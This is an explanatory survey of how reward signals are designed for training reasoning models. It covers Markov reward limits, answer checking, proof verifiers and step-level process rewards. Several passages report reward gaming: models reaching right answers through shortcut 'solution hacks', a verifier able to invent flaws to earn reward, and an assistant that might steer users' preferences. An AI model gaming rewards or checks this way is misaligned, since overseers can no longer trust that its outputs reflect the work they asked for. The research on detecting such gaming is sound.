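These failures vary in severity. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on care still ranks the right policy first, though it ranks some of the others wrongly. In the worst-case example, no weights make the balanced mixture the only winner, because equal weights produce a three-way tie and unequal weights favour A or B.

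### Caution and the running total

A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an even chance of earning 11 or nothing, although the second averages 5.5. Economists often model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The reliable policy then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. This caution satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but a Markov reward usually can't express it, because the same step would need a different reward depending on how much the agent had already earned. Under the square root, raising the total from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the score, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.83.

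Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals can differ only in zero point and unit. One total can't, for example, be the square root of the other, or follow any of the other curves that economists commonly use. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5. At 0.5, successive steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. An agent that takes one action on some steps and another on the rest can divide the total weight between them in any proportion, just as binary digits can represent any fraction. Each total changes linearly with this proportion, so if two rewards produce the same rankings and ties, their totals must be related by a straight line.

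The phrase "every conceivable trajectory" includes trajectories that the environment makes impossible. If only one route leads to each state, the state records the past, and a Markov reward can apply any curve to the final total. This is true of a language model whose state is all the text so far. Skalse and Abate acknowledge such exceptions, but they argue that building such a reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would stop working in a different one.

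### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, after the philosophical term for facts about possibility and necessity. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a robot exploring a building comes to a door. It can safely go through if the door opens from both sides, but going through breaks the instruction if the door locks behind it. The state and the action are the same in both cases, so a reward fixed in advance for that state and action will be wrong in one of them.

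Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce the ranking for a modal task in any one known environment, but that no single ordinary reward can do so in every environment unless the ranking doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

Such tasks could make agents safer when a simulation differs from the real world. An agent that has learned only to avoid unsafe states may still go right up to the edge of one, and that edge may be in a different place in the real world. If the agent instead learns to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe, it stays further from the edge.

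Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to train an agent on modal tasks. While learning its main task, the agent would also learn to estimate how well it could get back to the start from each state. The training software would multiply the main reward by a factor based on this estimate, so a move with no way back would earn nothing. They did not test the method. If it works, the agent still receives one number at each step, but the number depends on what the agent has learned about its environment. The obstacle is therefore that the designer doesn't know enough about the environment when writing the reward, and a vector of fixed rewards would have the same problem.

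### The case for several rewards

Vamplew and colleagues conclude that agents should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective, partly because a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a cleaning robot has three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. Neither of the first two beats the third on both measures, so a reasonable owner might choose the third. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the first two policies score 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is 5 or more. The third always scores 4, so no weights select it.

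Whether the owner loses anything depends on what she wants. Tossing a coin between the first two policies earns 5 and 5 on average, which beats the third policy's 4 and 4. She would prefer the third policy only if she wanted a balance in every attempt, and a single reward can encode that preference. The grader could wait until the end of an attempt and return the lower of the two totals, which is 4 for the third policy and 0 for each of the others.

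Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. If the designer combines several reward totals within each attempt and then averages over attempts, a single number for each whole attempt can express the same goals. Separate rewards can express more only if she averages each one over attempts before combining them, as in the worst-case example.

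A vector of rewards can be useful even when a single number would be enough. An agent that has learned to predict travel time, energy use and harm separately can adapt quickly when its owner changes their relative importance, while an agent that has learned only their sum must learn again. The agent with separate predictions can also explain which trade-off led to a decision. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. A system with separate objectives could recognise that the trade-off is unfamiliar and ask a person, or shut down safely if nobody is available.

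Proponents of this view also appeal to biology. Animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, and one brain region that seems to compare values on a common scale assigns food a higher value when the animal is hungry. This is weaker evidence against a single reward, because hunger is part of the animal's state and a Markov reward may depend on the state. A single reward can therefore give food a different value as hunger changes.

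Keeping the rewards separate doesn't remove the need to combine them, because each training step changes the policy's parameters in one direction. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a smooth function U(J₁, J₂) describes the goal, the algorithm can follow its slope. By the chain rule, that slope is

∇U = (∂U/∂J₁) · ∇J₁ + (∂U/∂J₂) · ∇J₂

At each step, this update is the same as the one for a weighted sum of the measures, but the weights change with the policy's performance. For a smoothed version of the worst-case goal, the lower measure gets more weight. An algorithm can therefore train a policy on some goals that no fixed weights can express.

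### The effect of memory

Most of these results rely on the Markov restriction, and Abel and Ho attribute the 2021 findings largely to it. If the grader can use the whole history, it can give the music robot 1 when the two rooms had different music and 0 otherwise. Sometimes the grader needs only a reward machine, a small program that tracks a few facts about the past and changes the rewards accordingly. For the robot that must not change direction, the program could store the first move and reward only moves that match it.

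Abel and colleagues left history out of the reward because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes a reward that depends on them hard to learn. Another reason is that it is unclear whether the agent's state should then include the history too.

Some goals cannot be expressed by a single reward, even with unlimited memory. Subramani and colleagues consider a designer who wants something to happen with at least a certain probability but gives no credit for exceeding it. Suppose a customs office must inspect at least half of all lorries. To encourage inspections, the reward must be higher for inspecting a lorry than for waving it through. But then a policy that inspects every lorry receives more reward than one that inspects half, although the office considers them equally good.

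Strict priority of care over speed is even harder to express, because when policies can choose at random, there may be no real-valued score that ranks whole policies correctly. Each possible level of care would need its own interval of scores for ranking speeds, and these intervals could not overlap. The number line can hold only countably many such intervals, which is too few for a continuum of care levels.

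The customs office's goal violates independence, as the limit on average length did, and strict priority violates continuity. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether these violations make such goals unreasonable.

Other ways of writing down goals have limits too. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. For example, linear temporal logic can express rules about order and timing, such as "visit A before B", but it only classifies each trajectory as passing or failing. In an environment without chance, it therefore can't strictly rank three deterministic policies.

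### The demand for a complete ranking

Skalse and Abate's main theorems require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Most of the difficulty disappears if the designer only needs one good policy to rank highest. A deterministic stationary policy always chooses the same action in the same state. The designer can make any such policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the action it would choose and −1 for every other action, because the policy then never receives a negative reward. The owner of the music robot could decide on jazz in the kitchen and classical in the living room, reward those choices, and get the variety she wanted.

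But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so she could program the policy directly. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that if a goal is defined by behaviour, as in the 2021 paper, the agent has little left to work out beyond carrying out that behaviour.

Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason. This is a good argument for ranking those policies correctly, but it doesn't extend to every possible policy, because misranking two policies that training would never reach does no harm.

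A weighted sum with a very large weight on care can rank infinitely many pairs of policies wrongly and still train a robot as careful as its owner wanted. A designer would therefore want to know how much worse the trained policy becomes when a Markov reward only approximates the goal, a question Skalse and Abate leave to future work.

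## The view that checking the final answer is enough

If a developer wants sound reasoning, a reward for correct final answers only approximates her goal. Defenders of answer checking accept this, but argue that a model rarely solves hard problems without reasoning well, and that an approximate reward is more useful than an ideal one if a program can compute only the approximate one.

### The case for an exact check

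A program can check millions of final answers with very little computation. A person who spent one minute grading each of the 5.3 million completions in DeepSeek's run would need about 44 years of full-time work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human grading costs more as chains of thought get longer. On the hardest tasks, even experts may need a model's help to find errors.

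An exact check is also hard to fool. A policy can learn a style that a reward model overrates, but no style will make a wrong number match the reference answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, limits this advantage to cases where the thing checked is the goal itself. Checking the final answer meets that condition if a developer wants only the right answer, but not if the developer wants a valid derivation.

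The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a comparison program wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and wrongly accepts 10% of wrong ones, at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The average policy gradient keeps its direction but becomes 20% smaller. In general, if the two error rates are a and b, the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − a − b, so it keeps its direction as long as a + b is less than 1. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims more broadly that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. The calculation assumes the errors are random, though. If the program always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it.

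Finally, checking only the answer leaves the model free to find its own methods. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. Worked solutions written by people often leave out the doubts and checks that led to them, so a model that copies them may never learn to check its own work.

### DeepSeek's result and its limits

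DeepSeek first published results for R1-Zero, a model it trained without worked examples, in January 2025. The model's rise to 77.9% on AIME is the best-known evidence for answer checking, though that figure comes from a later revision of the paper. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among 16 attempts at each problem. Both scores were well above the average for human competitors.

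According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried scoring individual reasoning steps early in the project but stopped, partly because steps were hard to define and judge. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work without step scores, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it did so. Its completions also grew longer, partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum completion length after about 8,200 training steps. Both length and accuracy jumped after that change.

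R1-Zero's chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, as one would expect when every right answer earns the same reward. In training R1-Zero's successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance in return for text that people could follow.

R1 also provides a rough test of the idea that human examples hold a model back. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable, conversational examples of reasoning, after which it scored 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, slightly more than R1-Zero. So the examples did no lasting harm on this test. The case for answer checking doesn't depend on such harm, because R1-Zero showed that a model could do without the examples.

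DeepSeek concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that the essentials were hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long.

### What developers rewarded in 2026

By the following year, developers had largely overcome the software problem. The report on Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 training environments built from real software projects in nine programming languages. Each environment contains a reported issue and two groups of tests. One group fails on the original code and should pass once the model has fixed the issue. The other already passes and should keep passing, which catches a fix that breaks something else. The tests check the finished code, so the model can search the files, run commands and revise its work in any order.

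These checks need maintenance. A test environment can crash for reasons unrelated to the model, so GLM-5's developers recorded the cause of each failure and excluded crashes from training. They also had a language model check a separate set of command-line tasks for exploits and shortcuts, and revise the tasks.

DeepSeek still used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model, which outputs only a number, with a language model that reasons about a completion using written criteria, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself did this grading, and DeepSeek trained it to grade as well as to answer. Moonshot AI had already combined verifiable rewards with a model's critique of its own work in *Kimi K2* (2025).

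The developers of Mellum 2 went further and trained only on prompts with an unambiguous programmatic check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". DeepSeek also used exact checks where they were available, but wanted to train on tasks without them too.

### Right answers reached by shortcuts

A model can get the right answer without doing the reasoning that a problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "solution hack" for a solution that reaches the correct answer but replaces that reasoning with a shortcut at an essential step. A solution isn't a hack just because its method differs from the reference solution's. They ask whether the shortcut replaces the central step, whether it avoids using the ability being tested, and whether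 the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that one candidate fits some of the conditions.

In one chemistry example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it had the right percentage, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. In another solution, a model first used the data to derive an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the same equation to rule out the alternatives.

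In their mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number theory that they say the problem was designed to test.

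To find out how common such solutions are, they had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one expert per solution. The experts judged 35.2% to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an automatic audit had flagged, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models take shortcuts. They used the labels to refine and test a judge in which three language models vote on each solution and no model votes on its own work.

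The judge then examined solutions to problems of increasing difficulty, up to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. It found these shares of solutions with shortcuts:

| Problems | All model versions | Newest version in each family |
|---|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

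These percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. The judge flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct on the two harder groups, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, at 48.1%, and the judge flagged about a fifth of its correct answers.

On the solutions with expert labels, the judge missed 40 of 103 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because there were more misses than false alarms, but that balance depends on how common hacks are. If these error rates held everywhere, the judge would undercount hacks only where they made up more than about 30% of solutions, and would overcount them below that. The low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are much rarer there. A separate correction, based on the expert labels and an earlier version of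 the judge, raised the estimates for the three strongest models in all three subjects, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. Shortcuts therefore seem to be common on hard problems, but the exact rates are uncertain.

Ren and colleagues also told models not to take shortcuts and let them say they could not solve a problem rigorously. On a set of difficult maths problems, the strictest instruction reduced reported accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Of the 13.3 percentage points lost, 7.3 came from answers the judge had counted as hacks and 6.0 from answers it had accepted, so the instruction also stopped the models from giving some good solutions.

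A milder instruction, which allowed a search if it was the intended method and covered every case, avoided this drawback. Across all three subjects, it reduced the share of solutions with shortcuts from 22.3% to 12.6%, while the share of correct, hack-free solutions rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.1%.

Ren and colleagues suspect that answer checking during training encourages these habits. If only a match with the reference earns a reward, guessing and checking always beats giving up. They suggest testing this by training models with different rewards. Their comparisons of successive models don't settle the question, because those models differ in much more than their rewards. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 Pro. In Anthropic's Claude Opus series, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over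 three versions and then rose to 35.2% in the next.

### When a search is a good solution

The six-primes example is weaker than it looks. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so once the model had found six consecutive primes with the right product, no other answer was possible, however it had found them. If its primality tests and multiplication were correct, the solution was a proof. Ren and colleagues agree that testing candidates can be legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the test is conclusive. Their objection to this solution therefore depends on what the question was meant to test.

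A teacher who sets an exam to find out whether a student understands a theorem learns little from an answer found by trying numbers. But a developer who is training a model to solve problems may accept a short search that settles the question, and may even prefer it to a page of algebra. The thallium solution also fails by the developer's standard, because the model had not ruled out the other salts. So a defender of answer checking can dismiss some, but not all, of the hacks that Ren and colleagues count.

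Checking individual steps wouldn't reliably separate the two kinds of case either. Every step of a search can be correct even if the search avoids the skill being tested. Ren and colleagues ran 226 solutions with correct answers through a checker that tested only for errors in individual steps. It passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions, often for small mistakes.

Defenders also reply, more generally, that rewarding right answers tends to favour good reasoning even though the grader checks only the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports this view with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct chain of thought and a correct answer.

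The effect depends on which approach succeeds more often. Suppose a model tries to derive the answer in 30% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. If 90% of derivations and 20% of guesses end in the right answer, the overall success rate is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

With the average reward of 0.41 as the baseline, derivations, which succeed 90% of the time, have a mean advantage of 0.9 − 0.41 = +0.49. Guesses, which succeed 20% of the time, have a mean advantage of 0.2 − 0.41 = −0.21, so training makes derivations more common. Now suppose that on a harder problem only 10% of derivations succeed, but guessing and testing succeeds 40% of the time because the answer is a small whole number. The average reward is then 0.31, and the mean advantage is −0.21 for derivations and +0.09 for guesses, so training makes guesses more common.

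Some of the results in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* fit this pattern. The judge found shortcuts in 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 16% of solutions in PHYBench, a difficult set of physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they don't claim to have shown this is the cause. If they are right, developers could keep the answer check and discourage guessing by choosing problems whose answers are hard to find by search.

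### Grading a whole proof

Many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often label flawed proofs valid. They therefore train a second language model, the verifier, to read a whole proof, list its problems and give it one score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw.

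The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. If its analysis had the required format, it earned

1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

so a score that was wrong by 0.5 earned half the reward. This reward had a loophole. Faced with a flawed proof, the verifier could invent a problem that wasn't there, give the correct low score, and still earn full marks.

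To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check the verifier's analyses. It learned to predict mathematicians' ratings of whether the problems in each analysis were real and justified the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier could lose its whole reward for inventing a problem even if its score was right. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, the increase isn't independent evidence that invented problems became rarer.

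The verifier could now train a model to write proofs. This model also had to assess its own work. For text in the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis

The verifier supplied the proof score, and accuracy was measured by the same formula as before. If the quality of the analysis is rated 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
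|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't fix a bad proof does better to report that the proof is bad, but a model that finds the flaw, repairs it and submits a good proof does better still.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for the verifier to spot, so Shao and colleagues ran it several times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every problem the verifier reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received their score. If none of the analyses contained a valid objection, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely,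 and the researchers found that they agreed well with expert judgement.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. The system used a great deal of computation. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Because the results are for the whole system, they don't show how much of its success came from rewarding proofs instead of answers.

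Whole-proof grading supports part of the case for outcome reward, because the policy still receives one number at the end, can use any method, and its steps don't need separate scores. But the grader is now a trained model that can be wrong, so developers lose the exact, low-compute check that made answer checking attractive.

### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof can restore the exact check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every inference follows from the axioms and results already proved, and rejects the proof if any does not. A pass/fail reward for the finished proof therefore depends on every step, even though the grader returns only one number. For example, Lean would reject a proof that relied on a false count of 34 multiples of 3 to reach 1,683.

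Lean's check doesn't guarantee that a proof is elegant or instructive. Lean would also accept a proof that adds all 33 numbers, because that establishes the total. It also doesn't check the informal chain of thought that a model writes before its formal proof, which could contain mistakes that never reach the final version. These limits matter little to a developer who just wants a true theorem, but they matter to one who wants to follow the model's thinking.

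A formal checker can also supply a reward when no one knows the answer in advance. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a method for training without labelled answers, in which a candidate answer is chosen by a vote among the model's attempts and the reward depends on a formal proof. Basing the reward on the vote alone would be risky, because most of the attempts may share the same mistake.

The same approach works for software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what a program should do, and the verifier tries to prove that it does so for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a training run that used this verifier as the grader, with eight completions for each prompt and almost 200,000 verifier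 calls. The average reward on problems held back from training rose sharply, to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. Later, the model improved more on the training problems than on the held-back ones.

The verifier's rewards were therefore useful for training, though the paper cautions that they don't by themselves show that the model got better at verifying programs. An exact checker prevents a model from earning reward with a false proof, but the model can still learn habits that work only on the problems it has practised.

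The checker also can't determine whether the formal statement matches what the developer intended. Suppose she wants a program that sorts a list, but she specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will correctly accept it. She must also specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, including repeats.

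## The view that each reasoning step should be scored

A formal checker checks every step of a proof, but it can't check the ordinary prose in which language models do most of their reasoning. Supporters of process reward want a grader to score each step of that prose. The grader is usually a process reward model (PRM), which can be wrong, so its feedback is more detailed than an answer check but less exact.

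### The case for process reward

Suppose a solution has ten steps and goes wrong at the seventh. An outcome reward of 0 makes all ten steps less likely, whereas scoring each step shows where the mistake is. If the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, its location carries about 3.3 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a pass/fail grade.

Step scores also let a developer reward sound reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of education, where a right answer without an understandable explanation may confuse a student. Software can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but it can't easily find false steps in the remaining solutions.

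Some tasks have results that are hard to measure or easy to manipulate. For example, an assistant trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, the assistant gets no reward for an action's later effect on those preferences. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

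Process feedback requires more expertise from graders. Software can measure a computer chip's area and power consumption, but only an expert can judge each decision in its layout. Graders will also tend to favour methods they understand. That makes the policy easier to supervise, but the developer may miss a better method that no grader would recognise.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They reported the final-answer error, which is the share of problems answered incorrectly, and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with correct answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

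One version of the 70-billion-parameter model learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
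| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

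With a majority vote, the two versions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the one trained only on right answers made many more mistakes in its reasoning. In one solution it multiplied correctly to reach 12 face masks, but wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The measured rates of reasoning errors are noisy, and the 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

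These results are weaker evidence for step scores than they first appear. The largest gap is between a model that imitated human solutions and one that did not, and imitation involves no step scores. Where only the reward model differed, the PRM's advantage was small, and it disappeared after reinforcement learning. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

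In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage on the harder MATH dataset. They paid people to label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose to label solutions that had wrong answers but that their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

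"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested reward models by best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks its answer. To score a whole solution, the process reward model (PRM) multiplies the probabilities it gives each step of being correct, so steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give about 0.85. The best PRM picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over the outcome reward model grew with N. On recent science and mathematics exams, with N at 100, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

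The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test with small ones. They used the large PRM instead of human labellers to grade the same sets of solutions, either step by step or as a whole. Step labels produced the better reward model at every dataset size. The experiments show that PRMs were good at choosing solutions, but they did not test whether a policy would learn well from PRM scores.

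Both comparisons came before reasoning models, and the problems they used soon became much easier for language models. By 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters could solve 96.7% of GSM8K by a majority vote over eight attempts (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*).

### Three things a step score can mean

Some step scores measure whether the step is valid, and others measure the chance of success. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each step by how much it changed that chance.

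The three meanings can disagree within one solution. Take the sum of the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100 again, and suppose the policy solves this problem half the time:

| Step | Valid | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 + 6 + 9 = 18, so keep adding one number at a time | Yes | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2. Multiplying is quicker: there are 34 multiples, with an average of 51 | No | 0.75 | +0.50 |
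| 3. Check: 99 / 3 = 33, so the count is 33 | Yes | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| 4. 33 × 51 = 1,683 | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The first step is true but unhelpful, because the thirty additions still to do leave many chances for error. The second contains a false count, but it introduces a much better method, and this policy usually notices the error. A grader of validity would reward step 1 and penalise step 2, while a grader of progress would do the reverse. If each step's score is the chance of success after that step, step 4 gets the highest score even though it raised that chance by only 0.05.

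Instructions to human labellers sometimes mix the question of whether a step is valid with the question of whether it can still lead to the right solution. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to find the first "major mistake", which could be either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to label. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so step 3 would count as incorrect even though it repairs the solution. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also stops there, because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. Stopping at the first mistake works for short solutions, but reasoning models often make mistakes and then fix them, and the steps that fix them earn no credit.

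What the scores mean also determines how to combine them. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is valid. If the scores are chances of success, the product for the example is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 1.00, or about 0.18, even though the solution ends in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score for chances of success, since it already reflects the whole solution. In their tests, this worked better for PRMs trained on chances of success and worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language-model judge.

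### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The changes in the last column of the example add up to 0.50, which is the final chance of 1.00 minus the initial 0.50. Any other route to the right answer would have the same total, while any route to a wrong answer would total −0.50 because the chance of success would end at 0. A policy that maximises this sum therefore still maximises its share of right answers.

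Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999, for the bonuses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) introduced earlier. Researchers call Φ the potential and the method potential-based shaping. If a completion passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and γ is 1, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum telescopes to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The starting state s₀ is the bare prompt, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every completion. If the designer also sets Φ to 0 for all finished texts, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the policy writes. Adding the same constant to every completion's reward can't change which policy is best. With γ below 1, the discounted sum is γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the same argument applies.

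In the example, Φ is the chance of success until the text is finished, when it becomes 0. The four bonuses are −0.25, +0.50, +0.20 and −0.95. The outcome reward of 1 is added at the last step and changes −0.95 to +0.05, so the four totals match the last column of the table. Rewarding changes in the chance of success is therefore the same as giving an outcome reward plus a shaping bonus.

The bonus can still make learning faster. GRPO would reinforce all four steps equally because the answer was right. An algorithm that credits each step with the change it makes in the estimated chance of a right answer would make step 1 less probable and step 2 more probable. If the estimates are exact, both algorithms push the policy in the same direction on average, but the second has less noise from later steps. If the estimates are wrong, crediting only the immediate change can push the policy the wrong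 way. Crediting each step with all the rewards that follow it avoids this bias, because the potentials then act only as a baseline.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states does not have this form, it changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. A bonus of one point for every valid step does not have this form. A solution with nine valid steps and a wrong answer would earn 9, while a four-step solution with the right answer would earn only 5, even with an outcome reward of 1 included.

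Sometimes, however, a developer wants to change the task so that it rewards sound method. Potential-based shaping can help her locate errors, but it can't reward sound method, because a lucky guess and a careful derivation earn the same total if both end in the right answer. She has to make the grade of the finished text depend on whether its steps are valid, like the developer in the earlier example who gave a right answer a total of −0.3 because it followed from a false count. She can then use shaping to spread that grade over the steps without changing the best policy.

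### Labels from people and from sampling

Human marking is the most direct way to get labels for validity. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous, which left labels for 9,856 steps.

A PRM can learn from the position of the first mistake alone. If it gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, then the probability it assigns to the first mistake being at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. Training raises the probability of whichever position the annotator marked.

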